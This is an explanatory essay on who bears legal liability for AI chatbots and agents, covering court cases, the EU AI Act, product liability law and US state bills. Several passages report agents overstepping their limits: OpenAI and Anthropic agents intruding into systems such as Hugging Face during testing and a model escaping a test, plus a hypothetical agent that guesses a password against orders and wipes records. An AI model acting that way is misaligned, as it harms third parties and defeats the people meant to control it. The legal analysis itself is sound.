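By the 1990s, companies' computers were ordering goods from each other. This worried lawyers, because a contract normally needs two parties who intend to make it. In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote a model law, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, to remove the doubt. Every US state except New York has adopted it. Under the Act, two "electronic agents" can make a binding contract even if no person looks at the terms.

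An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. That is close to what engineers now mean by an agent, but the drafters' official comments called such a program "a tool" of the person who employs it. The drafters wrote that the employer of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They based their claim about responsibility on the claim that the tool has no goals.

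They also relied on the obedience claim, assuming that an electronic agent can perform only within its "preset programming". But they thought that within the Act's useful life, developments in AI might produce programs able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", which would learn from experience and change their own instructions. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover such programs. The comment leaves open whether the user of an autonomous agent should still be responsible for everything it does.

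In another comment, the drafters wrote that the intention needed for a contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". In their examples, one business usually does both. A car maker, for instance, programs its computer to order parts within set limits and then uses it. But a shopping agent's developer programs it and a customer uses it, and the two may want different things. The law firm Proskauer points out that a developer could make its agent prefer a shop that has a commercial deal with the developer. The customer would then owe money for a purchase that partly reflected the developer's intention.

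Proskauer gives examples of what else could go wrong. A customer asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs. Another customer sets a $100 limit for running shoes, and the agent spends £250. Proskauer thinks the Act points towards holding the customer to the purchase. The customer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but in their terms of service, developers tend to disclaim responsibility for what their products do, and some require the customer to cover the developer's losses.

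The Future of Privacy Forum, in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, also expects agents' purchases to bind their users, but notes that people can cancel if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Under the official comments, this exception is narrow. It covers a person's own slip in dealing with someone else's machine, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. The person must report the slip promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The drafters mostly left disputes over a machine's mistakes to the ordinary law of mistake, so the exception may be little help to the owner of 101 two-packs.

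The shop can't see what the customer told the agent, which is a good reason to make the customer bear the loss at first. This reason doesn't depend on whether the agent has a will of its own, and it would apply equally to a human assistant who misheard. It also doesn't settle whether the developer should repay the customer afterwards.

### Is a shopping agent simply its user?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing about whether treating an agent as the customer's tool also gives it the customer's permissions. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied publicly that an assistant working on a customer's instructions has the customer's permissions,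 so a shop that allows the customer must allow the assistant too.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary order against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Neither ruling was final, and the case is about access to a website, not about who pays for a bad purchase.

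Even if Perplexity is right that the purchase is the customer's act, it could still lose on access. A private club can refuse to admit an employee sent by a member to collect a parcel, even though the errand is the member's. Comet is also more than an extension of the customer, because a company with its own commercial interests designs and updates it.

### Two chatbots that made promises

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not reduce fares after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives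 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase is Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. Rivers called the argument remarkable and rejected it, because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and the airline was responsible for the whole site. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

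In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the decision an incremental step beyond earlier law on "pre-programmed automated tools". That may be right, but Rivers's reasoning applies whether a chatbot follows a script or has learned from data. He couldn't have known which kind this was, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. It comes from a small-claims body whose decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

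A company in China did win such a case. Its chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus and, when the user objected, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if its answer proved wrong. The user sued the company for 9,999 yuan. In a decision that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI lacks the legal status to make a promise, and that the company hadn't made this promise through the chatbot. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. It found that the company had taken reasonable precautions, including warnings that answers might be inaccurate.

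Rivers and the Chinese judges agreed that a chatbot isn't a person. In British Columbia this helped the customer, because it meant the chatbot's words were the airline's, while in Hangzhou it helped the company, because it meant the promise was nobody's. So even if a machine can't be held responsible for what it does, it doesn't follow that some person must be.

The facts explain much of the difference. An airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about matters such as fares, and Moffatt spent money because of the answer. Few people would expect a company to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus, and the user hadn't shown a comparable loss. Both results are reasonable, although the chatbot's statements were false in each case.

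### The vendor and the spreadsheet

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that the laws on employers didn't apply to it. *Can AI Discriminate?*, an article on the case, says Workday compared itself to a firm that teaches people to use Microsoft Excel and is then sued over what the spreadsheet does.

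The federal laws Mobley relied on define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday was such an agent if Mobley's account was accurate, because employers had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, a person or company that acts for another, and refers to Workday, not its software.

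Lin accepted that many software vendors aren't agents in this sense. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet "is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire". By contrast, Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin's distinction depends on the job the employer delegated, not on how the other company did it. Karnofsky would call a program a tool if it ranked applicants and left every decision to a manager, whereas Lin treated recommending candidates as part of the hiring decision. Her distinction applies whether or not the program learns. She relied on an earlier case about a benefits administrator whose mortality tables led to higher payments for men, a calculation a clerk could do by hand.

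Before ruling, Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The employers couldn't have intended to discriminate, since they didn't know what the tool did. If the vendor doesn't count as their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the law to prevent that kind of gap, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by saying it handed its hiring to someone else, or to an AI.

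Her ruling only let the case go forward. She had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age discrimination part of the case. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a hearing on whether to split their claims into individual lawsuits is set for 9 March 2027.

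Workday still describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), its latest argument is that the disputed features came from two different companies and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. This argument is better than the comparison with Excel because evidence can test it. The software is closer to Lin's spreadsheet if every employer really set its own criteria, but Workday looks more like an outside recruiter working for thousands of firms if the same model scored everyone.

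### Whose words are in an AI overview?

Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI overview, above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing house and a German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed its supposed tricks and advised readers how to respond. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

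The publisher and a related company went to the regional court in Munich. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. As a search engine operator, it would be liable only if it failed to act after someone told it about an obvious violation. At the hearing on 23 April, Google's lawyers added that users can check the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly.

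The judges ruled against Google on 28 May. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarises their reasons. The overview was in its own words, it contained claims that none of the sources made, and treating it as a list of search results would have left the publisher with no remedy, because the publisher couldn't sue the websites for false claims they hadn't made. Lin had made much the same argument about a gap in the law.

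The judges also rejected the argument that readers could check the links themselves. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and they saw no reason to treat an overview differently. They added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to check every link.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself ordinary. Although nobody at Google had written the text, the judges treated it as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. German courts can, without proof of fault, order whoever directly causes such a violation to stop, so it didn't matter whether anyone at Google could have foreseen the mistake.

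The interim order forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards the publisher no compensation. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. A higher court could choose a milder rule. The Munich judges considered one, under which Google's duty to check would begin only after a complaint, but it wouldn't have helped Google because the publisher had complained in February.

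### Product, service or speech

In the United States, the hardest cases involve teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's death. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. It also argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service, not a product.

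In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on either ground. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She let the company rely on its users' speech rights, but wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the boy's death.

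Separating design from ideas works well for age checks. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot's output, because a model's tendency to flatter a lonely user or go along with a dangerous plan comes from its training, which is part of the design. If a court treated all such output as design, the maker would be responsible for nearly all of it, but treating it all as ideas would let a company train a model carelessly and face product claims only over its menus and settings.

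In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. Schneier highlights three points from OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025: the boy had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, the company offers ChatGPT "as is" with no promise of accuracy, and the parents' claims would restrict protected speech. These are a defendant's arguments, not court findings. Misuse is a common defence in product cases, but it is weaker when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. The defence also relies on treating ChatGPT as a tool in the user's hands, even when the user is a distressed child.

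### Do the companies have it both ways?

In a November 2026 essay, Schneier argues that these cases form a pattern. When a state wants to regulate a chatbot's output, the company calls it protected speech. When the output hurts someone, the company blames the machine or the user, or says that no sensible person would rely on the chatbot. Schneier adds that Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, was expressive and that Grok's output was protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name.

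The charge has several parts, and it helps to look at where each company tried to place responsibility:

| Company | Where it placed responsibility |
|---|---|
| Air Canada | Denied liability for its chatbot without saying who was liable |
| Workday | The employers who configure the software and decide whom to hire |
| Google, in Munich | The websites it summarised, and readers who could have checked |
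| OpenAI, in *Raine* | The user who got round the safeguards |
| xAI, over Grok's posts | A code update |

Most of the companies took the instrument view, describing their systems as tools and blaming the people who used them or whose information went into them. Only Air Canada came close to blaming the machine, and Schneier is wrong to write that the airline told the tribunal its chatbot was a separate legal entity. xAI's statement about the code update is also a poor example of blaming the machine. People at xAI are responsible for its code, so the statement was closer to an admission, and it was made to the public, not as a defence in court.

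Schneier has a stronger case when he says that companies claim an author's protection while avoiding an author's liability. The companies can reply that a defendant may plead alternative defences, even inconsistent ones, and risks losing any it leaves out. They can also reply that these defences are often consistent. For example, the publisher of a chemistry textbook can argue both that the book is protected speech and that a reader who made a bomb misused it.

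Character Technologies also argued that its users have a right to receive speech. Schneier objects that the First Amendment presumes a speaker who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed, but a reader's right to read something doesn't obviously depend on what kind of thing wrote it. Calling output speech also doesn't make it immune from legal liability. Schneier cites a Massachusetts court's 2017 manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself.

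Google's positions are the hardest to reconcile. For years it told American courts that its search results were its own opinion, but when a Minnesota company sued it for defamation over an AI overview, it answered that the system had merely summarised the web. Google could say that its opinion lies in the choice and order of the results, and that it doesn't endorse the pages any more than a newspaper endorses the readers' letters it prints. That is a fair answer for a list of links, but not for an overview like the one in Munich, which made accusations that none of the linked pages contained.

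### Responsibility without obedience

In 1972 the judges could plausibly say that State Farm's computer had followed its programmers' directions. In the later cases, judges held companies responsible for other reasons, which apply whether or not anyone wrote the rule that produced the output. Rivers relied on the airline's responsibility for its own website, Lin on the job that employers had delegated to Workday, and the Munich judges on Google's control over the AI it offers. Some legislatures have also passed laws that stop companies from using the AI as an excuse.

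Giving up the obedience claim takes away an argument that could help people who have suffered harm. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he hadn't shown that Workday meant its software to discriminate. Under the precedents she followed, even showing that Workday knew about the effect would not have been enough. If Samuel had been right that a machine's apparent intentions are always its programmers', Mobley could have attributed the software's apparent intentions to Workday. He can still sue over the software's unequal effects, because that claim doesn't require intent. The user in Hangzhou had no such alternative and lost because he couldn't prove fault.

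The same problem could arise when agents do something a person could go to prison for. Schneier notes that nobody at OpenAI explicitly chose to break into Hugging Face. American computer crime law generally requires intent, so it would be hard to convict anyone of the break-in, even though OpenAI has never denied that the agents were its own.

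## Laws and bills: tool, product or person

Legislators can change the law, while judges have to apply it even when it requires an intention that nobody had or carelessness that nobody can prove. Since 2010, officials and lawmakers have tried treating robots and AI systems as tools and as products, and a few have proposed treating them as persons.

### Robots as tools and products

In September 2010, two British research councils, which distribute public money for research, brought together a group of roboticists, lawyers and social scientists to write principles for robotics. The novelist Isaac Asimov had addressed his famous laws to the robots themselves. The group addressed its five principles to the people who design, sell and use them:

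- Robots are "multi-use tools", and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans, "not robots, are responsible agents", and should design and run robots to comply with the law.
- Robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured, and their makers shouldn't exploit vulnerable users by hiding that they are machines.
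- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group could call a robot both a tool and a product because it did not specify who was responsible for the harm, and its notes allowed the user and the maker to share that responsibility.

The principles never became law, and they were partly recommendations about what to build. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write them, had argued the same year that people could build robots they would owe something to, but shouldn't. Her argument doesn't depend on robots continuing to behave like tools.

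### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament said that the more autonomous robots are, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" in the hands of a maker, owner or user. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of paying for the damage robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option, for the long run, was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" and make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

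In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of personhood fitted them. A robot couldn't have the status of a human being, they said, because it would then have human rights. It couldn't have the status of a company either, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

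The experts' point about capability is weaker now that an agent can run a shop or break into a company's network, but their point about companies is still good. An electronic person can pay for damage only with money that somebody has given it, so the new status provides no compensation that insurance couldn't. The Parliament came round to this view in October 2020, when it asked for rules that would make the operators of high-risk AI pay for harm without proof of fault and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

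### The AI Act as product safety law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, borrows its structure from the rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. For a program that sorts job applications, it works roughly as follows:

1. The provider, usually the developer, states the program's *intended purpose*, meaning the use described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.
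2. The purpose determines the risk class. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It lists others, including recruitment, as high-risk, and imposes few duties or none on most of the rest.
3. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the provider must test and document the program, and must design it so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.
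4. The employer must assign competent people to do the overseeing.

Lawmakers thus made human oversight a legal duty rather than an assumption. The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But a provider can supply a stop button and a warning without ensuring that anyone uses the button or heeds the warning. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

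General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write poems, diagnose a rash and reject a job applicant. The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, had no separate rules for them. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added a chapter based on a model's abilities instead of its purpose. The chapter presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

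Agents are even harder to fit into this scheme. A shopping agent isn't on the high-risk list, so its provider has no duty to build in the human oversight that a CV-sorting program needs. Suppose a shopkeeper who uses the agent to order stock also tells it to "deal with the job applications". That one instruction may change the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and under the Act, anyone who makes such a change takes on a provider's duties, which suit a software company far better than a shopkeeper.

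### An inquiry into things that were not yet for sale

The Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), its first test concerns intrusions that summer by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", in remarks reprinted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

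*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. It hasn't found that either company broke the law, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all.

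The dispute is about an exemption for research. The Act doesn't apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test, and the model that did most of the damage was a research model, so the companies have a reasonable argument. There are two replies in the text of the Act, neither of them conclusive:

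- The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as trying a system out for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody meant the agents to leave.
- Providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research before release.

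An exemption like this makes sense for toasters, because a faulty prototype endangers only the factory until the maker starts selling it. Lawmakers assumed much the same about AI, as did Narayanan and Kapoor, who placed nearly all the danger in deployment. But a model that can get out of a test can harm the public before it has any customers. If the Commission's lawyers can't bring such harm within the Act, legislators will have to narrow the exemption or leave the harm to the ordinary law on computer crime and compensation.

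### Software as a product in Europe

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give injured people compensation. Compensation falls mainly under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which replaces one from 1985. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It settles an old dispute by stating that software is a product, and its preamble specifically mentions AI systems.

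Under the directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective.

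The lawmakers accepted that a machine may behave in ways nobody built into it, and treated this as a property of the machine for which its maker should be responsible. To hold the maker responsible, they didn't need Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's.

However, only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used solely for work. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs may have a claim, but Hugging Face, as a company, would have had none even if the directive had applied in July.

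The Commission had planned a second law for some of the remaining cases. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Companies harmed by somebody else's agent therefore still depend on national negligence laws, which differ between member states.

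### Four kinds of American rule

American lawmakers have mostly acted state by state. Their laws and bills have very different effects because of their wording, though they may all seem to write "AI is just a tool" into law.

| Kind of rule | Example | Key wording or effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies personhood | Idaho, in force since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Which person pays |
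| Bars a defence | California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 | No defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" | Whether the defendant was at fault |
| Classes chatbots as products | New Jersey's A5607, in committee | Providers must "ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury to a user" | Harm to people who aren't users |
| Makes developers liable for unintended acts | The federal SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Final wording |

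**Denying personhood.** Idaho's law denies personhood to animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects as well as AI, and its sponsors were at least as concerned with campaigns to give rights to rivers. Utah's 2024 law forbids the state's public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four states now have such laws. They rule out making an AI itself pay for harm, but no American court had done that. The court in Hangzhou also held that an AI isn't a person, and the injured user got nothing.

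**California bars the defence that the AI did it.** The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The legislators therefore accepted that AI has autonomy and objectives, but refused to let anyone use these as an excuse. The law firm Baker Botts connects this with a 1979 remark from IBM that a computer can never be held accountable. IBM concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision, whereas California lets AI make the decision and holds people accountable for it.

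The law may change the outcome of fewer cases than its wording suggests, and Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which the California Legislature clarified with amendments in September 2025. A developer can't argue, "The agent did it by itself, so we aren't liable," but it can argue, "Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this." In many cases the second argument will rest on the same facts as the first.

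A Kentucky proposal of September 2026 applies the idea to crime. State representative Adrielle Camuel wants the law to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The proposal targets people who use AI to commit crimes (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). It would cover a fraudster who blames a chatbot, but it doesn't seem to help when an agent does what would be a crime and no person intended one, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

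The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over careless design, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to avoid this liability.

New Jersey's bill is stricter. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, notes that companies usually call their chatbots services, platforms or tools. The bill would make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and would cover businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them. It passed its first committee five to one, with one abstention, on 19 October 2026 and awaits a second. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain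 harms but excuse those that had made reasonable efforts.

A duty to ensure that a chatbot causes no injury, taken literally, goes beyond ordinary product liability, which requires a defect. A kitchen knife can cut someone without being defective, and someone can burn a hand while following a sound recipe from a chatbot. Courts would probably have to decide what counts as a chatbot "causing" an injury, and could end up looking for a defect anyway.

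**Liability for unintended actions.** The SAFE AI Act addresses the kind of harm that OpenAI's agents did. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would treat the lack of human intent as a reason to hold the developer liable, whereas in the Workday case the lack of intent protected the company from one of the claims.

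### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware, where about 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering a limited form of AI personhood, while other states deny it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the case for the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, a legal entity whose daily business an AI agent would manage. An AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It would have one owner, a person or a business, who would have to keep enough money in it. The owner wouldn't have to pay the AIC's debts unless they had failed to fund it or had used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

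The companies would exist only within a supervised 30-month trial. A committee would approve each company and could suspend it. Each company would have to tell its trading partners what it was, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that people will let agents run businesses whatever the law says, and that it is better to give such a business a name, some money and a record of its activities than to let it move offshore, out of any court's reach. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a partial example, a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. But the argument about offshore businesses is weak. Somebody who wants to run an anonymous agent beyond the courts won't apply to a committee that includes Delaware's attorney general, so the trial would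 attract the operators who are already easiest to find.

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay also have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would chair the committee. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Quinn reports that many of the records that companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, which would make it difficult for outsiders to judge the trial. On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the bill.

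*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026) proposes an unusual answer to the problem of intent. Under the bill, courts would presume that an agent intended everything it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen, and that it knew any fact it could derive from its training. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had relied on a program's lack of volition, but the Delaware bill would have courts treat an agent as if it had volition.

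For a large language model, the presumption about knowledge would cover an enormous amount. A court applying the Delaware rule could treat Mythos 5, for example, as knowing that its attacks during testing would harm real people, regardless of the reasoning it produced. But the person suing would have proved the intent of a company that may have very little money to pay damages.

### One harm under four rules

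Suppose a florist pays for an AI agent, asks it to collect prices from the public part of a wholesaler's website, and tells it not to log in. The agent guesses a password anyway, gets into the wholesaler's system and wipes its order records, which costs the wholesaler $200,000 to fix.

| Rule | Who pays | What the wholesaler has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers for the agent | The florist, up to $200,000 | That the agent was the florist's |
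| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or nobody | Who was careless, and that this caused the damage |
| Strict product liability | The developer, if the law covers this kind of loss | That the agent was defective and caused the damage |
| AI personhood | The agent's own company, up to the money it holds | That the company's agent did it |

*User liability* treats the agent entirely as the florist's tool, so the florist is liable despite the order not to log in. Employers are similarly liable when an employee breaks a rule in the course of the job. One advantage is that the wholesaler doesn't have to understand the software. But a florist may not have $200,000, and the developer, the only one able to fix the fault, pays nothing unless the florist can recover the money from it.

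*Negligence* makes people liable for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites it as the state's existing rule. The florist was probably careful. The developer may have been careless if it released the agent after its own tests had shown the agent guessing passwords, but the wholesaler would need the test records to prove this. If the developer tested the agent well and found nothing, the wholesaler bears the whole loss. California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't change that, because the developer's defence would be that it took care.

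*Strict product liability* looks like the wholesaler's best hope, since an agent that breaks into computers against orders is surely less safe than people are entitled to expect. But the wholesaler would get nothing under the new European directive, because it is a business and its order records are business data. New Jersey's proposed duty wouldn't help either, because it protects users and the wholesaler wasn't using the chatbot. In other American states, the claim may depend on whether a court treats software as a product and lost records as property damage. The developer would be much more likely to have to pay if the agent had wiped a private computer belonging to the florist's neighbour. The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap if its final wording covered businesses.

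Under *AI personhood*, the agent's company owes the debt. If the florist owns the company and has put $40,000 into it, the wholesaler can recover at most that amount from the company and loses the other $160,000, although it may still be able to sue the developer for carelessness. The $40,000 came from the florist, so a person still pays, but less than under the first rule. A lawyer told Spotlight Delaware that the purpose of any limited liability company is to protect its owners from the business's debts.

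The florist's protection could be weaker than it looks. Under Delaware's draft, a company has adequate capital only if its assets exceed all its debts, including possible ones, by a minimum amount. A company with $40,000 fails that test once its agent has done $200,000 of damage. If the owner then has to make up the shortfall, the protection fails when it is needed. If the capital only had to be adequate before the accident, the protection remains and the wholesaler bears the loss.

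These four rules distribute the loss among the florist, the developer and the wholesaler, and none of it falls on the machine. Under three of them, the wholesaler can easily end up bearing most of it.

### Who gains from limited liability

Ordinary companies have limited liability too, and lawmakers accept the losses this causes because people would otherwise be afraid to invest. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities differ from ordinary firms in ways that make this trade-off worse.

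The most obvious difference is that they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. Suppose the florist's chain uses 50 agents and has to provide $40,000 for each:

| | Money available | One agent does $200,000 of damage | All 50 do $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 50 agents | $2 million | Victim recovers everything | Victims recover 20% |
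| 50 companies with one agent each | $40,000 per company | Victim recovers 20% | Victims recover 20% |

The owner puts in $2 million either way, but splitting the business lets the owner avoid paying $160,000 of the damage in the middle column. This would be difficult under Delaware's trial, because a committee approves each company, but not under a permanent law that let anyone register an AIC online.

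The last column illustrates Zucca's other worry. Pooling money works for fifty human shopkeepers because they are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. But if fifty agents run on the same model, they may all guess passwords after the same faulty update, and putting them in one company would not help. Only the developer can prevent such a failure, and Zucca estimates that developers bear a small fraction of the harm under current rules.

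Requiring more capital, as insurance regulators do, would not be enough either. They require an insurer to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure expected once in 500 years may fall entirely outside that standard, so a company that spent money to prevent it could still face the same capital requirement.

Zucca doesn't reject limited liability for AI entities, but he would add up the liability of all the entities one owner controls. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold money to cover that liability. A 2025 Missouri bill would have partly achieved the first of these aims. According to the Missouri House of Representatives, it would have let courts make parent companies pay if they had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary.

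These remedies are sensible, but they remove much of the reason for personhood. If the owner's entities are liable together and the developer is responsible for the model, plaintiffs will mostly pursue the owner and the developer. The agent's company would still provide a convenient name for contracts and a place to keep records, but an ordinary company could do the same.

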